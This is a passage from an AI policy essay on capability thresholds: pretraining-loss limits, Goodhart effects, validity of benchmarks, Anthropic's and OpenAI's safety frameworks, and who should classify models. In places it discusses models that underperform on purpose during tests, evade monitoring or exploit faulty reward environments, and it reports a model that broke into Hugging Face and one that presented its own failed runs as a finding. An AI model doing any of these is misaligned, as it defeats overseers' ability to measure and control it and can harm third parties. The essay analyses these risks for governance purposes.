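GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica gives the same comparison and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan made this point.

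The comparison is strong evidence that loss and capability can diverge. It doesn't show that they usually do, because all these models are from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was improving its models mainly after pretraining. Models from 2026 might show a different pattern.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Changing the training mix or test format can change the loss, and 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks a company could avoid a limit this way while giving up almost nothing.

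Third, companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each with a task and a way to score the result. If the scoring is faulty, training rewards the wrong behaviour. For example, a coding environment might check a program on only three inputs, so a model could get full marks by memorising the three answers. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones helped cause some recent incidents.

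The danger is plausible, although the evidence for it here comes from one company's experience, and Kaplan says only that the path "may" be worse. It is also a reason to limit both kinds of training, so OpenAI could accept the argument without giving up a limit on loss.

Kaplan suggests tracking three other measures alongside loss:

- the model's overall capability once all its training is complete
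- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The last of these addresses recursive self-improvement much more directly than loss does, and it resembles the acceleration threshold in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki's limits already include "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. They mainly differ over how much the limits can rely on loss.

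### How much a limit would slow progress

If reinforcement learning keeps improving models after pretraining stops, a limit on pretraining loss slows AI progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and their developers trained them to work through a problem at length before answering.

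Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version and adjusted it so that different ways of dividing text into tokens didn't affect the comparison. The next step was to fit a linear equation to the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a separate index from Anthropic's:

ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The number *c* is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss. Ivanov found it to be 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%). At these rates, developers who could not lower their loss would gain about 14 points in two years, compared with 27 without a limit.

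The equation fits the data well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also repeated the calculation with loss measured on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and the result hardly changed. Using only one developer's models sometimes changed the result more, but 52% of those results stayed within the margin of error.

Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. It also describes a period when nobody had limited loss, so developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would presumably move staff and computing power to the second stage, and progress there would speed up. Ivanov therefore treats halving as the most that a limit could achieve, if the results transfer at all.

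Another reason to expect a smaller effect is that the sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the gain from moving from ordinary chatbots to reasoning. In Kaplan's figures, that move raised OpenAI's score from 127 with GPT-4o to 142.5 with o1 at the same loss. If points on the two indexes are roughly comparable, that is more than two years of gains at Ivanov's rate. Another invention of that size would considerably weaken a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

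They still support the proposal, since a partial slowdown provides some extra time. Halving the rate of progress would be a large effect by the standards of most AI policy.

### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

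The change of pace makes it hard to choose a limit. Suppose a company has a model at 0.76 and the first limit is 0.70. The company would reach the limit in nearly three years at the old rate, but in less than five months at the new one. Companies might agree to a limit that looks distant and then have almost no time to develop the monitoring they need before passing it.

Loss also gave a poor picture of progress before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anyone watching only OpenAI's loss would have missed that acceleration.

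The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of how the company measured loss. OpenAI admits that the amount of test data is small. It may also not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, that it introduced with GPT-4o. If one tokenizer divides a passage into 300 tokens and another into 250, the same total loss of 240 averages 0.80 per token with the first and 0.96 with the second. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase raises the tokenizer problem but expresses doubt that the acceleration is an artefact.

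Ord has also objected that OpenAI tests its models on code, while developers have been training recent models on more code. A falling loss might then reflect improvement on code in particular. Ivanov replies that loss on code correlated strongly with loss on other text. This supports using loss as a general measure, but the finding comes from open-weight models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's curve would bend as sharply on other text. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing loss per character on several kinds of text.

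Even a perfectly measured loss curve wouldn't show which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, an online discussion, quotes an earlier writer's similar complaint that the impact of GPT-3 had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard set of test sentences.

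Yudkowsky's remark is a bigger problem for using loss to set limits than for using it to describe progress. Historians of AI can note afterwards that mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76, but someone choosing a limit has to know beforehand what abilities will appear past it. OpenAI's answer is to make the limit depend on monitoring, which should help against both expected and unexpected abilities. That is reasonable, but it means the loss figure marks a point to pause and check rather than the start of any particular danger.

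### How duties can spoil a measure

Kaplan's second and third objections are examples of a general problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. This observation, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that carries rewards or penalties, because people change their behaviour to get the score they want and the score no longer measures what it did before.

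OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief. Its staff used loss to plan their own work, so they had good reason to measure it honestly. This may be part of why loss has been a good research tool. A limit based on loss would give the company a reason to want the measured loss to be higher.

This pressure is unusual because developers normally want their models to look good on tests. Lowering a model's loss generally takes real improvement, but raising it is easy. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

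A less extreme version would be harder to spot. Suppose a company alters a model with a loss of 0.76 so that it gives 1% of the test tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average to 0.96, barely better than GPT-3.5's.

Some measures stay reliable even when duties depend on them, despite Goodhart's law. Blood alcohol limits have worked for decades, even though drivers have a strong interest in low readings. Drivers can lower the alcohol in a blood sample only by having less alcohol in their blood, and the police control the test. A measure becomes unreliable when people gain from a different score, can change the score without changing what it represents, and are unlikely to get caught.

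A limit on loss meets the first condition, since stopping is expensive. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The letter Z shows that it meets the second. Whether it meets the third depends on the auditors. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and datasets, then briefly retrain the model to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. This would probably expose the crude tricks.

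Cases are harder to judge when a company has an honest reason for the change. It might train a model to predict several tokens at once, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or use data that happens to worsen the loss in a way that brief retraining can't reverse. Auditors would then have to decide what counts as cheating when the company itself might not know. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, a related proposal to limit the computing power companies spend on improving AI, Westover and Sheffield (2026) require a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. Pretraining loss was not designed to meet that requirement.

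Good auditing also can't prevent companies from shifting effort from pretraining to other kinds of training. A developer can report its loss truthfully, stay above the limit and still make its model far more capable through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss then becomes a worse guide to overall AI capabilities, even though it still measures pretraining accurately.

A third response is to keep researching better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these methods would accumulate during a pause. If the limit were later relaxed or a company broke it, progress could quickly return to near its original path. Anyone who stole the methods could benefit too. The group notes that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem and would prefer a limit that also restricted research into pretraining methods.

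### Whether several measures are harder to game

Both companies would use other measures alongside loss, which should generally help. A developer that artificially raises its loss will still have to explain a high score on a capability index, and the index will also rise if a developer shifts its effort to reinforcement learning. But the benefit depends heavily on how the measures are combined.

Kaplan's figures can show the difference. Suppose companies must stop if a model's loss falls below 0.88 or its index score exceeds 145, both limits invented for this example.

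| Model | Loss below 0.88 | Index above 145 | Stopped if either limit is enough | Stopped only if both are crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | No | No |
| o1 | No | No | No | No |
| o3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A rule that applies when a model crosses either limit covers both the model with the strongest pretraining and the one with the highest overall score. If a model must cross both limits, the rule covers neither, and a company can avoid it by manipulating whichever measure is easier. Averaging the measures has a similar weakness, because a false score on one could offset a true score on another. But under the stricter either-limit rule, each added measure is another way to stop a model that poses no unusual danger.

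Several measures also give less protection if one trick defeats them all. A model that performs badly on purpose during tests could lower both its capability score and its score for evading monitors. Loss is a useful addition because testers measure it before reinforcement learning, which is probably the stage most likely to teach a model to behave differently when tested. The letter Z trick, by contrast, would affect loss but might barely affect a benchmark score.

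Larsen and colleagues expect companies and auditors to improve the standard over time by noticing obvious gaming and amending the rules. That is a sensible way to run a limit, but it makes loss less useful for describing progress. Each time auditors replace the test data or change how they calculate the score, new figures can no longer be compared with the series that began with GPT-3.5. Researchers could continue the series by measuring several models with both the old and new methods at each change, if companies still had the old models and were willing to retest them.

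## The argument for separate definitions

A limit on pretraining loss would have a weakness even if every company measured honestly, because a loss figure doesn't show which abilities a model has. General levels and capability indexes have the same weakness. According to measurement theory, a test score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so a definition that works for describing a system's overall capability may not work for judging whether it could enable a particular harm.

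### What makes a score valid

Many specialists in psychological and educational testing hold that validity has to be judged for each use of a test's scores, rather than for the test itself. Suppose a university admits students who do well in a general English exam, because past students with high marks could follow lectures. An airport that hired air traffic controllers on the same marks would be drawing a different conclusion from them, so it would need other evidence, for example that high scorers can understand pilots over a bad radio link.

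Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this view to AI benchmarks. They write an inference from benchmark scores as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores of a set of models support a conclusion only when combined with assumptions. Researchers should therefore state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence.

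A test score most easily supports the conclusion that a model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind. This is reasonable if the model didn't train on the test questions and they are a large enough random sample of their kind. But a random sample of general tasks, however large, doesn't support a conclusion about growing viruses. That conclusion needs further assumptions, which differ from those needed to assign a general level.

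| | How capable is it overall? | Could it enable this harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cover a wide range of cognitive work | Cover the steps that now stop attackers |
| Comparison | Skilled people | The same attackers without the model |
| Attempts | Typical performance | The best result an attacker could get by trying repeatedly |
| Gaps in ability | One gap barely matters | One gap at an essential step may prevent the harm |

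A model that solves a laboratory problem 20% of the time does badly on that item in a general test. But an attacker who could recognise a correct answer and made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Tests for dangerous capabilities also rely on assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how testers use proxy tasks, such as answering open-ended questions, to judge whether a system is near a threshold for severe harm. They may also run trials that measure how much better people do at a difficult task with the system's help. The thresholds can be fairly abstract, so testers need to understand how an attack would work before choosing suitable tasks.

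Separate definitions are needed even if one rejects the idea that a test is valid only for a particular use. On the rival view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account, a test is valid if it measures the attribute in question, for instance because the attribute causes the scores. Even if a benchmark measured general ability perfectly, the ability to help with weapons would be a different attribute and would have to be measured separately.

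By the validity argument, evidence that a general level describes progress well doesn't automatically support using it as a safeguard trigger. A supporter of a single scale would have to validate it separately for that use, and might succeed.

Many AI benchmarks lack good evidence even for their original use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that more than half of these had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It recommends stating how scores are meant to be interpreted, and what decision depends on them, before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

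General benchmarks also omit some hazards. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI rules. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Public tests have since begun to cover such hazards. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025) includes self-proliferation. But an index built from benchmarks without such questions can't provide direct evidence about these hazards.

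### Two hard cases

A program that designs toxic proteins better than any person and does nothing else would be a Superhuman Narrow system on the Levels of AGI. The chess program Stockfish has the same label, so the label can't distinguish the two. A definition that starts from the harm can distinguish them. For example, one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its biological threshold at enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon.

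The policy then lists different tests for different kinds of model. For models trained on DNA, proteins and chemicals, testers check whether the models can predict complex biological interactions and then whether they can help design harmful substances. For language models, testers start with public biology benchmarks and then compare the models' answers about weapons development with those of experts. One threshold therefore covers systems that would be far apart on a general scale.

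A threshold written only for beginners might still miss a protein-design program, just as a general level does. The program is of little use to someone with introductory biology, who would have to make the protein, but it could help a trained chemist a great deal. A beginner would have a better chance of success if a general agent ran the program and explained the laboratory work. General ability would then add to the hazard, and testers who examined the two systems separately might not notice.

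A separate definition can also be imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policy 10% for how well it quantified its thresholds.

The opposite case is a broadly able system without the hazardous skill. Suppose a hypothetical model, Alder, matches the best professionals at nearly everything, but gives bad advice on viral experiments because its developer removed virology from the training data. If a general scale places Alder at Level 4 and requires biological safeguards at that level, the developer would have to pay for filters that prevent almost no harm and might block some of biologists' innocent questions about bacteria.

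Alder is a less convincing counterexample than the protein designer. Testers may have failed to draw out a skill that it has. Even if Alder does lack the skill, a very able model can acquire it. A user could give Alder virology papers to read, and a thief with a copy of the weights could train it on them. Alder's general level might be a better predictor than its current virology score of what it could do after a week of this.

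Alder's general level is therefore reasonable evidence that its weights need strong security, but not that it needs biological filters.

### How closely general scores track hazardous skills

These cases matter less if they are rare. If general scores predicted dangerous capabilities almost perfectly in real models, one scale would be good enough most of the time.

The best-known evidence for a close link between general and dangerous capabilities is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues. They found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. But the models they tested are now obsolete, and many safety benchmarks measure things other than dangerous capabilities, such as truthfulness.

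A strong correlation between hazard test scores and general ability has two possible explanations. Helping with a weapon may depend on general ability, so both increase together. Or the hazard test may mostly measure reading comprehension and general knowledge, especially if it uses multiple-choice questions. Psychologists look for this problem by checking discriminant validity, which is whether a test has only a weak correlation with tests of different things. For example, a virology test that ranks models in exactly the same order as a law exam may not measure much knowledge of virology.

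*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies a more exact check to 56 benchmarks. Its method, item response theory, estimates a model's underlying ability from its answers to individual questions. If two benchmarks with the same label measure the same ability, estimating it from both together should better predict the model's answers. Researchers could run the same check on a general benchmark and a test of hazardous skills.

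The more recent *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta compared a new programming model with three open models of similar capabilities. The tests covered biological and chemical knowledge and the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. The new model did no better than the other three. This is consistent with general ability limiting hazardous skill, but four models are far too few to estimate how closely the two are correlated.

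Anthropic found it hard to use increases in a model's scale to predict when a hazard would appear. Its 2023 safety policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote on its policy page that it couldn't predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques and had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

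There is also a statistical reason why a strong overall correlation may be little help near a threshold. Suppose general and hazardous scores have a correlation of *r* = 0.9 across all models, from the weakest to the strongest. The leading models are much more alike in general ability. If their general scores vary only a fifth as much (*k* = 0.2), and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, the correlation among them is:

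*rk* / √(*r*²*k*² + 1 − *r*²) ≈ 0.38

In this example, a general score easily distinguishes a 2023 chatbot from a current model, but it is a poor guide to which of two current models has the dangerous skill. Developers and regulators usually need to know about current models.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, has also tested leading models on some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results as it would an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria. Their overall index scores were also close, at 164 and 166.

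However, a high index score doesn't mean that a model can do such work unaided. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer versions of both. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the top two scores on the index.

An attack, like the tasks in the October tests, is a long piece of work in which one bad decision can spoil the result. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A general score doesn't show whether a model will make a mistake like that at a critical step. The tasks were useful, not dangerous, so the comparison with weapons is only an analogy.

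An overall score can even put two models in the wrong order for a particular field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated a separate index for software engineering, on which Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Fable 5.1 therefore led in the field closest to hacking, although it was two points behind overall. Separate scores for each field would reduce this problem, but they would not give a single general level.

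General scores are an even worse guide to what models tend to do. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular chatbot rating based on people's votes for answers, which means that one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores on biological hazards, so even the direction of the relationship seems to depend on the test. A company deciding whether to release Larch would need to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests as well as whether it could fulfil them.

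### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists have long classified hazards separately from the protections against them. They sort organisms into four risk groups by how serious a disease they cause, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, which describe their equipment, design and working practices. Staff can work on an open bench at Biosafety Level 1, while at Level 4 they use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

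Organisms in Risk Group 4 generally need a Level 4 laboratory, but the risk group alone doesn't determine the laboratory level. The US government's manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, bases the level on the planned work as well as the organism.

| Organism | Risk group | Level for routine work on patient samples | Level for producing large quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
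| HIV | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The anthrax bacterium | 2 | 2 | 3 |

HIV is in the higher risk group, but it doesn't spread through the air, so staff can safely test blood samples at Level 2. Anthrax is in the lower group, but people could inhale spores released from large quantities. The World Health Organization's 2020 laboratory manual moved away from numbering both risk groups and laboratory levels, partly because people kept assuming that an organism's risk group determined the laboratory's level.

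The biosafety system supports defining hazards separately from safeguards, but it isn't direct evidence for separating hazards from general progress, because a risk group already describes harm. The closest biological equivalent to a general capability scale might rank organisms by complexity. A more complex organism isn't necessarily more dangerous. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes and people handle it in their kitchens, while the Ebola virus has seven and requires a Level 4 laboratory.

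### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, but at first it used one number for both the hazard and the protection. Under the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, "ASL-2" described both a model with certain capabilities and the measures for handling it safely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

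A shared number is easy to remember, but "ASL-3" could mean either that a model had become more dangerous or that Anthropic had made it more secure. If the company installed stronger protections early, it might seem to be announcing a danger it hadn't found.

In Version 2.0, from October 2024, "Capability Thresholds" described the abilities that would require stronger protections, and the ASLs became standards for the protections themselves. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, current models needed the ASL-2 standards, while abilities such as helping to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons required ASL-3. Anthropic also divided ASL-3 into a security standard and a deployment standard, so a threshold could require either or both.

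With separate definitions, Anthropic could revise one side without changing the other.

| Version | Date | Main change to thresholds or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
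| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and introduced reports that quantify risk across all the company's deployed models |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI research |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 2.2 shows the benefit and the danger of this flexibility. Anthropic could correct a security standard without reclassifying any model, but it could also weaken a protection without having to argue that its models had become less dangerous.

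The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had installed the ASL-3 safeguards and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. Having separate names for thresholds and safeguards also made it easier to describe a third case, which arose in May 2025 when Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

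Separate definitions didn't make the thresholds easy to test. One AI research threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. Because this narrow definition was so difficult to apply, Anthropic had already added a duty based on a broader comparison between models. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities.

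General progress is also part of the research threshold in version 3.1. The previous version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could interpret as doubling researchers' productivity or as doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic clarified that it meant the second. Applying this threshold requires a general measure of progress, such as a capability index, which a descriptive scale can supply. It also requires evidence that AI caused the acceleration, which such a scale can't provide.

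### OpenAI's five stages and its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has used separate definitions for progress and hazards since it first had both. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a ladder of five stages on the way to AGI:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems about as well as a highly educated person.
3. Agents can take actions for a user.
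4. Innovators can help with invention.
5. Organisations can do the work of an entire organisation.

Staff and investors can use the stages to see roughly where the technology is heading, but an agent that books holidays and one that breaks into computers would both be at the third stage.

The Preparedness Framework, which predates the ladder, makes that distinction. Version 2, from April 2025, has three "Tracked Categories" of hazard: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented ones. A model can be Critical in one category and below High in the others. OpenAI was also able to move persuasion out of the framework in version 2 without redefining any stage of progress.

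OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets a specific Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can meet in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

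After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did meet this threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. On Epoch's general index, Sol scored 162 and Astra 166.

The model with the higher general score was the one that crossed OpenAI's threshold, which is a fair point in favor of a single scale. But the index didn't show that a threshold lay within the four points between the two models' scores. OpenAI found that out by testing the model's skill at cyber attacks. Fable 5.1's score of 164 is between the two, so the index alone doesn't indicate which side of the threshold it would be on.

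The Preparedness Framework's own definitions have gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, objected that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment. On that reading, a model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking could avoid those safeguards. The review also noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

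In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the rewrite it announced in August is meant to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from December 2023. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

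As part of its response, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, regardless of the category of hazard. The validity argument can support this rule because a model's overall ability is reasonable evidence that it might do something its developer hasn't predicted.

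## The argument for separate owners

When OpenAI requires monitoring for any model "of Sol capability or higher", its own staff decide what counts as Sol capability, test the model and apply the rule. Separate definitions of progress and danger don't change that, because one company can own both definitions. The argument for separate owners is about who makes each decision, so it would matter even if everyone agreed on the definitions.

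### Five roles

Anyone who owns a scale with duties attached can have up to five roles. For Larch, the hypothetical model that can help a novice with virus work, they would be:

- Writing the definition, which means deciding what counts as substantial help with a biological weapon.
- Measuring, for example by giving novices laboratory problems with and without Larch and recording how they do.
- Assigning the level, which means judging whether those results meet the definition.
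- Ordering the safeguard, such as filters, stronger security or a delayed release.
- Hearing a challenge from a developer who thinks the classification is too strict, or from an outside biologist who thinks it is too lenient.

Developers usually hold most of these roles under their own safety policies, though they may invite outsiders to help with testing. With autonomy certificates, an outside issuer would instead test the agent and assign its level.

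### Who should classify a model

The case against letting developers classify their own models starts from the fact that classification takes more judgement than reading a pass or a fail off a test, so it matters who does it. Developers sometimes have to rely on subjective judgement, as Anthropic did with its AI research threshold, and novel hazards are unlikely to be easier to assess.

The next premise is that people who gain from a particular answer tend to lean towards it. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a common fund and had some readings taken again. These auditors were 80%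 less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Smoke readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about an AI model.

The last premise is that outsiders cannot easily correct a developer's biased classification. Before release, only the developer has the weights, the training records and the full test results. Outsiders can test the public version later, but by then a thief may have copied the weights, or the model may have done damage inside the company.

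These premises give a good reason to take the third role, assigning the level, away from the developer. The case for taking away measurement as well is weaker, since an outsider with enough access can repeat the developer's tests. The same reasoning rules out some outsiders. A rival gains if a competitor has to stop, and a regulator may be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product, so both have a reason to rate models as more dangerous than they are.

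### Who should impose the duties

Suppose a university team with no stake in any company maintains a good scale of general capability. The team can establish that a model performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. But before anyone forbids the model's release, someone has to weigh the attacks a ban might prevent against the medicines it might delay, and decide how much risk the public should bear.

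The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, makes that weighing explicit. It treats protections against catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains, given the likelihood and size of each. Scientists can help estimate both, but they can't work out how many faster cures would justify a 1% chance of an outbreak just from knowing how a virus spreads.

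People subject to such a decision should also be able to contest it or remove whoever made it. Voters can replace a government and companies can take an agency to court, but neither can do much about a research group whose label triggers legal requirements.

Governments often let experts make binding decisions. Central bankers set interest rates, for example, and medicines agencies decide which drugs people may buy. But a law gives those experts their task, limits it and usually provides for appeals. The argument for separate owners therefore allows scientists to impose duties if they have a mandate, which a group that publishes a scale on its own initiative doesn't have.

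### The costs of splitting the roles

Developers know their models best. They have seen the training data and the failed experiments, and they know which prompts bring out a skill. An outside tester with only a chat window might easily rate Larch as harmless. This is a strong reason to have developers run tests and hand over everything they find, but not a reason to let them decide the final rating. OpenAI had that knowledge and still underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

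Splitting the roles also takes time. If five developers each submit six models a year and each assessment occupies one team for four weeks, the assessments take 120 team-weeks a year and require at least three teams. With only two, the queue grows every month, and the agency has to delay harmless models or approve some without assessing them properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one proposed framework, similarly argues that a requirement to assess models before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

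Delay would be less dangerous if any owner could add a safeguard alone and needed outside agreement only to remove one. A developer would never have to wait for permission to block dangerous answers. Delays would then mainly affect releases, which could still be harmful when a new model could, for instance, help hospitals find flaws in their software before attackers do.

A subtler problem is that a regulator using someone else's scale also gets changes it didn't choose. If Epoch AI added new benchmarks to its index and recalculated the scores, a legal limit of 165 might cover a model in May and exempt it in June, even though nobody at Epoch meant to change the law. US federal agencies already address this problem for engineering standards. When an agency writes an outside standard into a regulation, it adopts one dated edition, and later revisions have no legal effect until the agency adopts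 them too.

A fixed edition goes out of date, however. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires an official to consider advances in efficiency when setting that threshold. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, points out that the official may only raise the threshold, and so couldn't lower it to keep up with more efficient training.

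### The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on a milestone in AI progress. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The agreement later included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces how the wording changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

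OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. That definition was adequate for a mission statement, but lawyers would have struggled to determine when a system met it. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete test, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would have AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

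This made the clause easier to apply but made the description worse. A system that cured several diseases but earned little wouldn't have counted as AGI, whereas a very profitable advertising system might have.

Who owned the decision to declare AGI mattered as much as how AGI was defined. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that before October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI. That month, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration and reduced what Microsoft stood to lose.

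| Period | Who could declare AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights and the revenue share would end, as would its rights to confidential research methods if they hadn't already expired in 2030. It would keep rights to models and products until 2032 |
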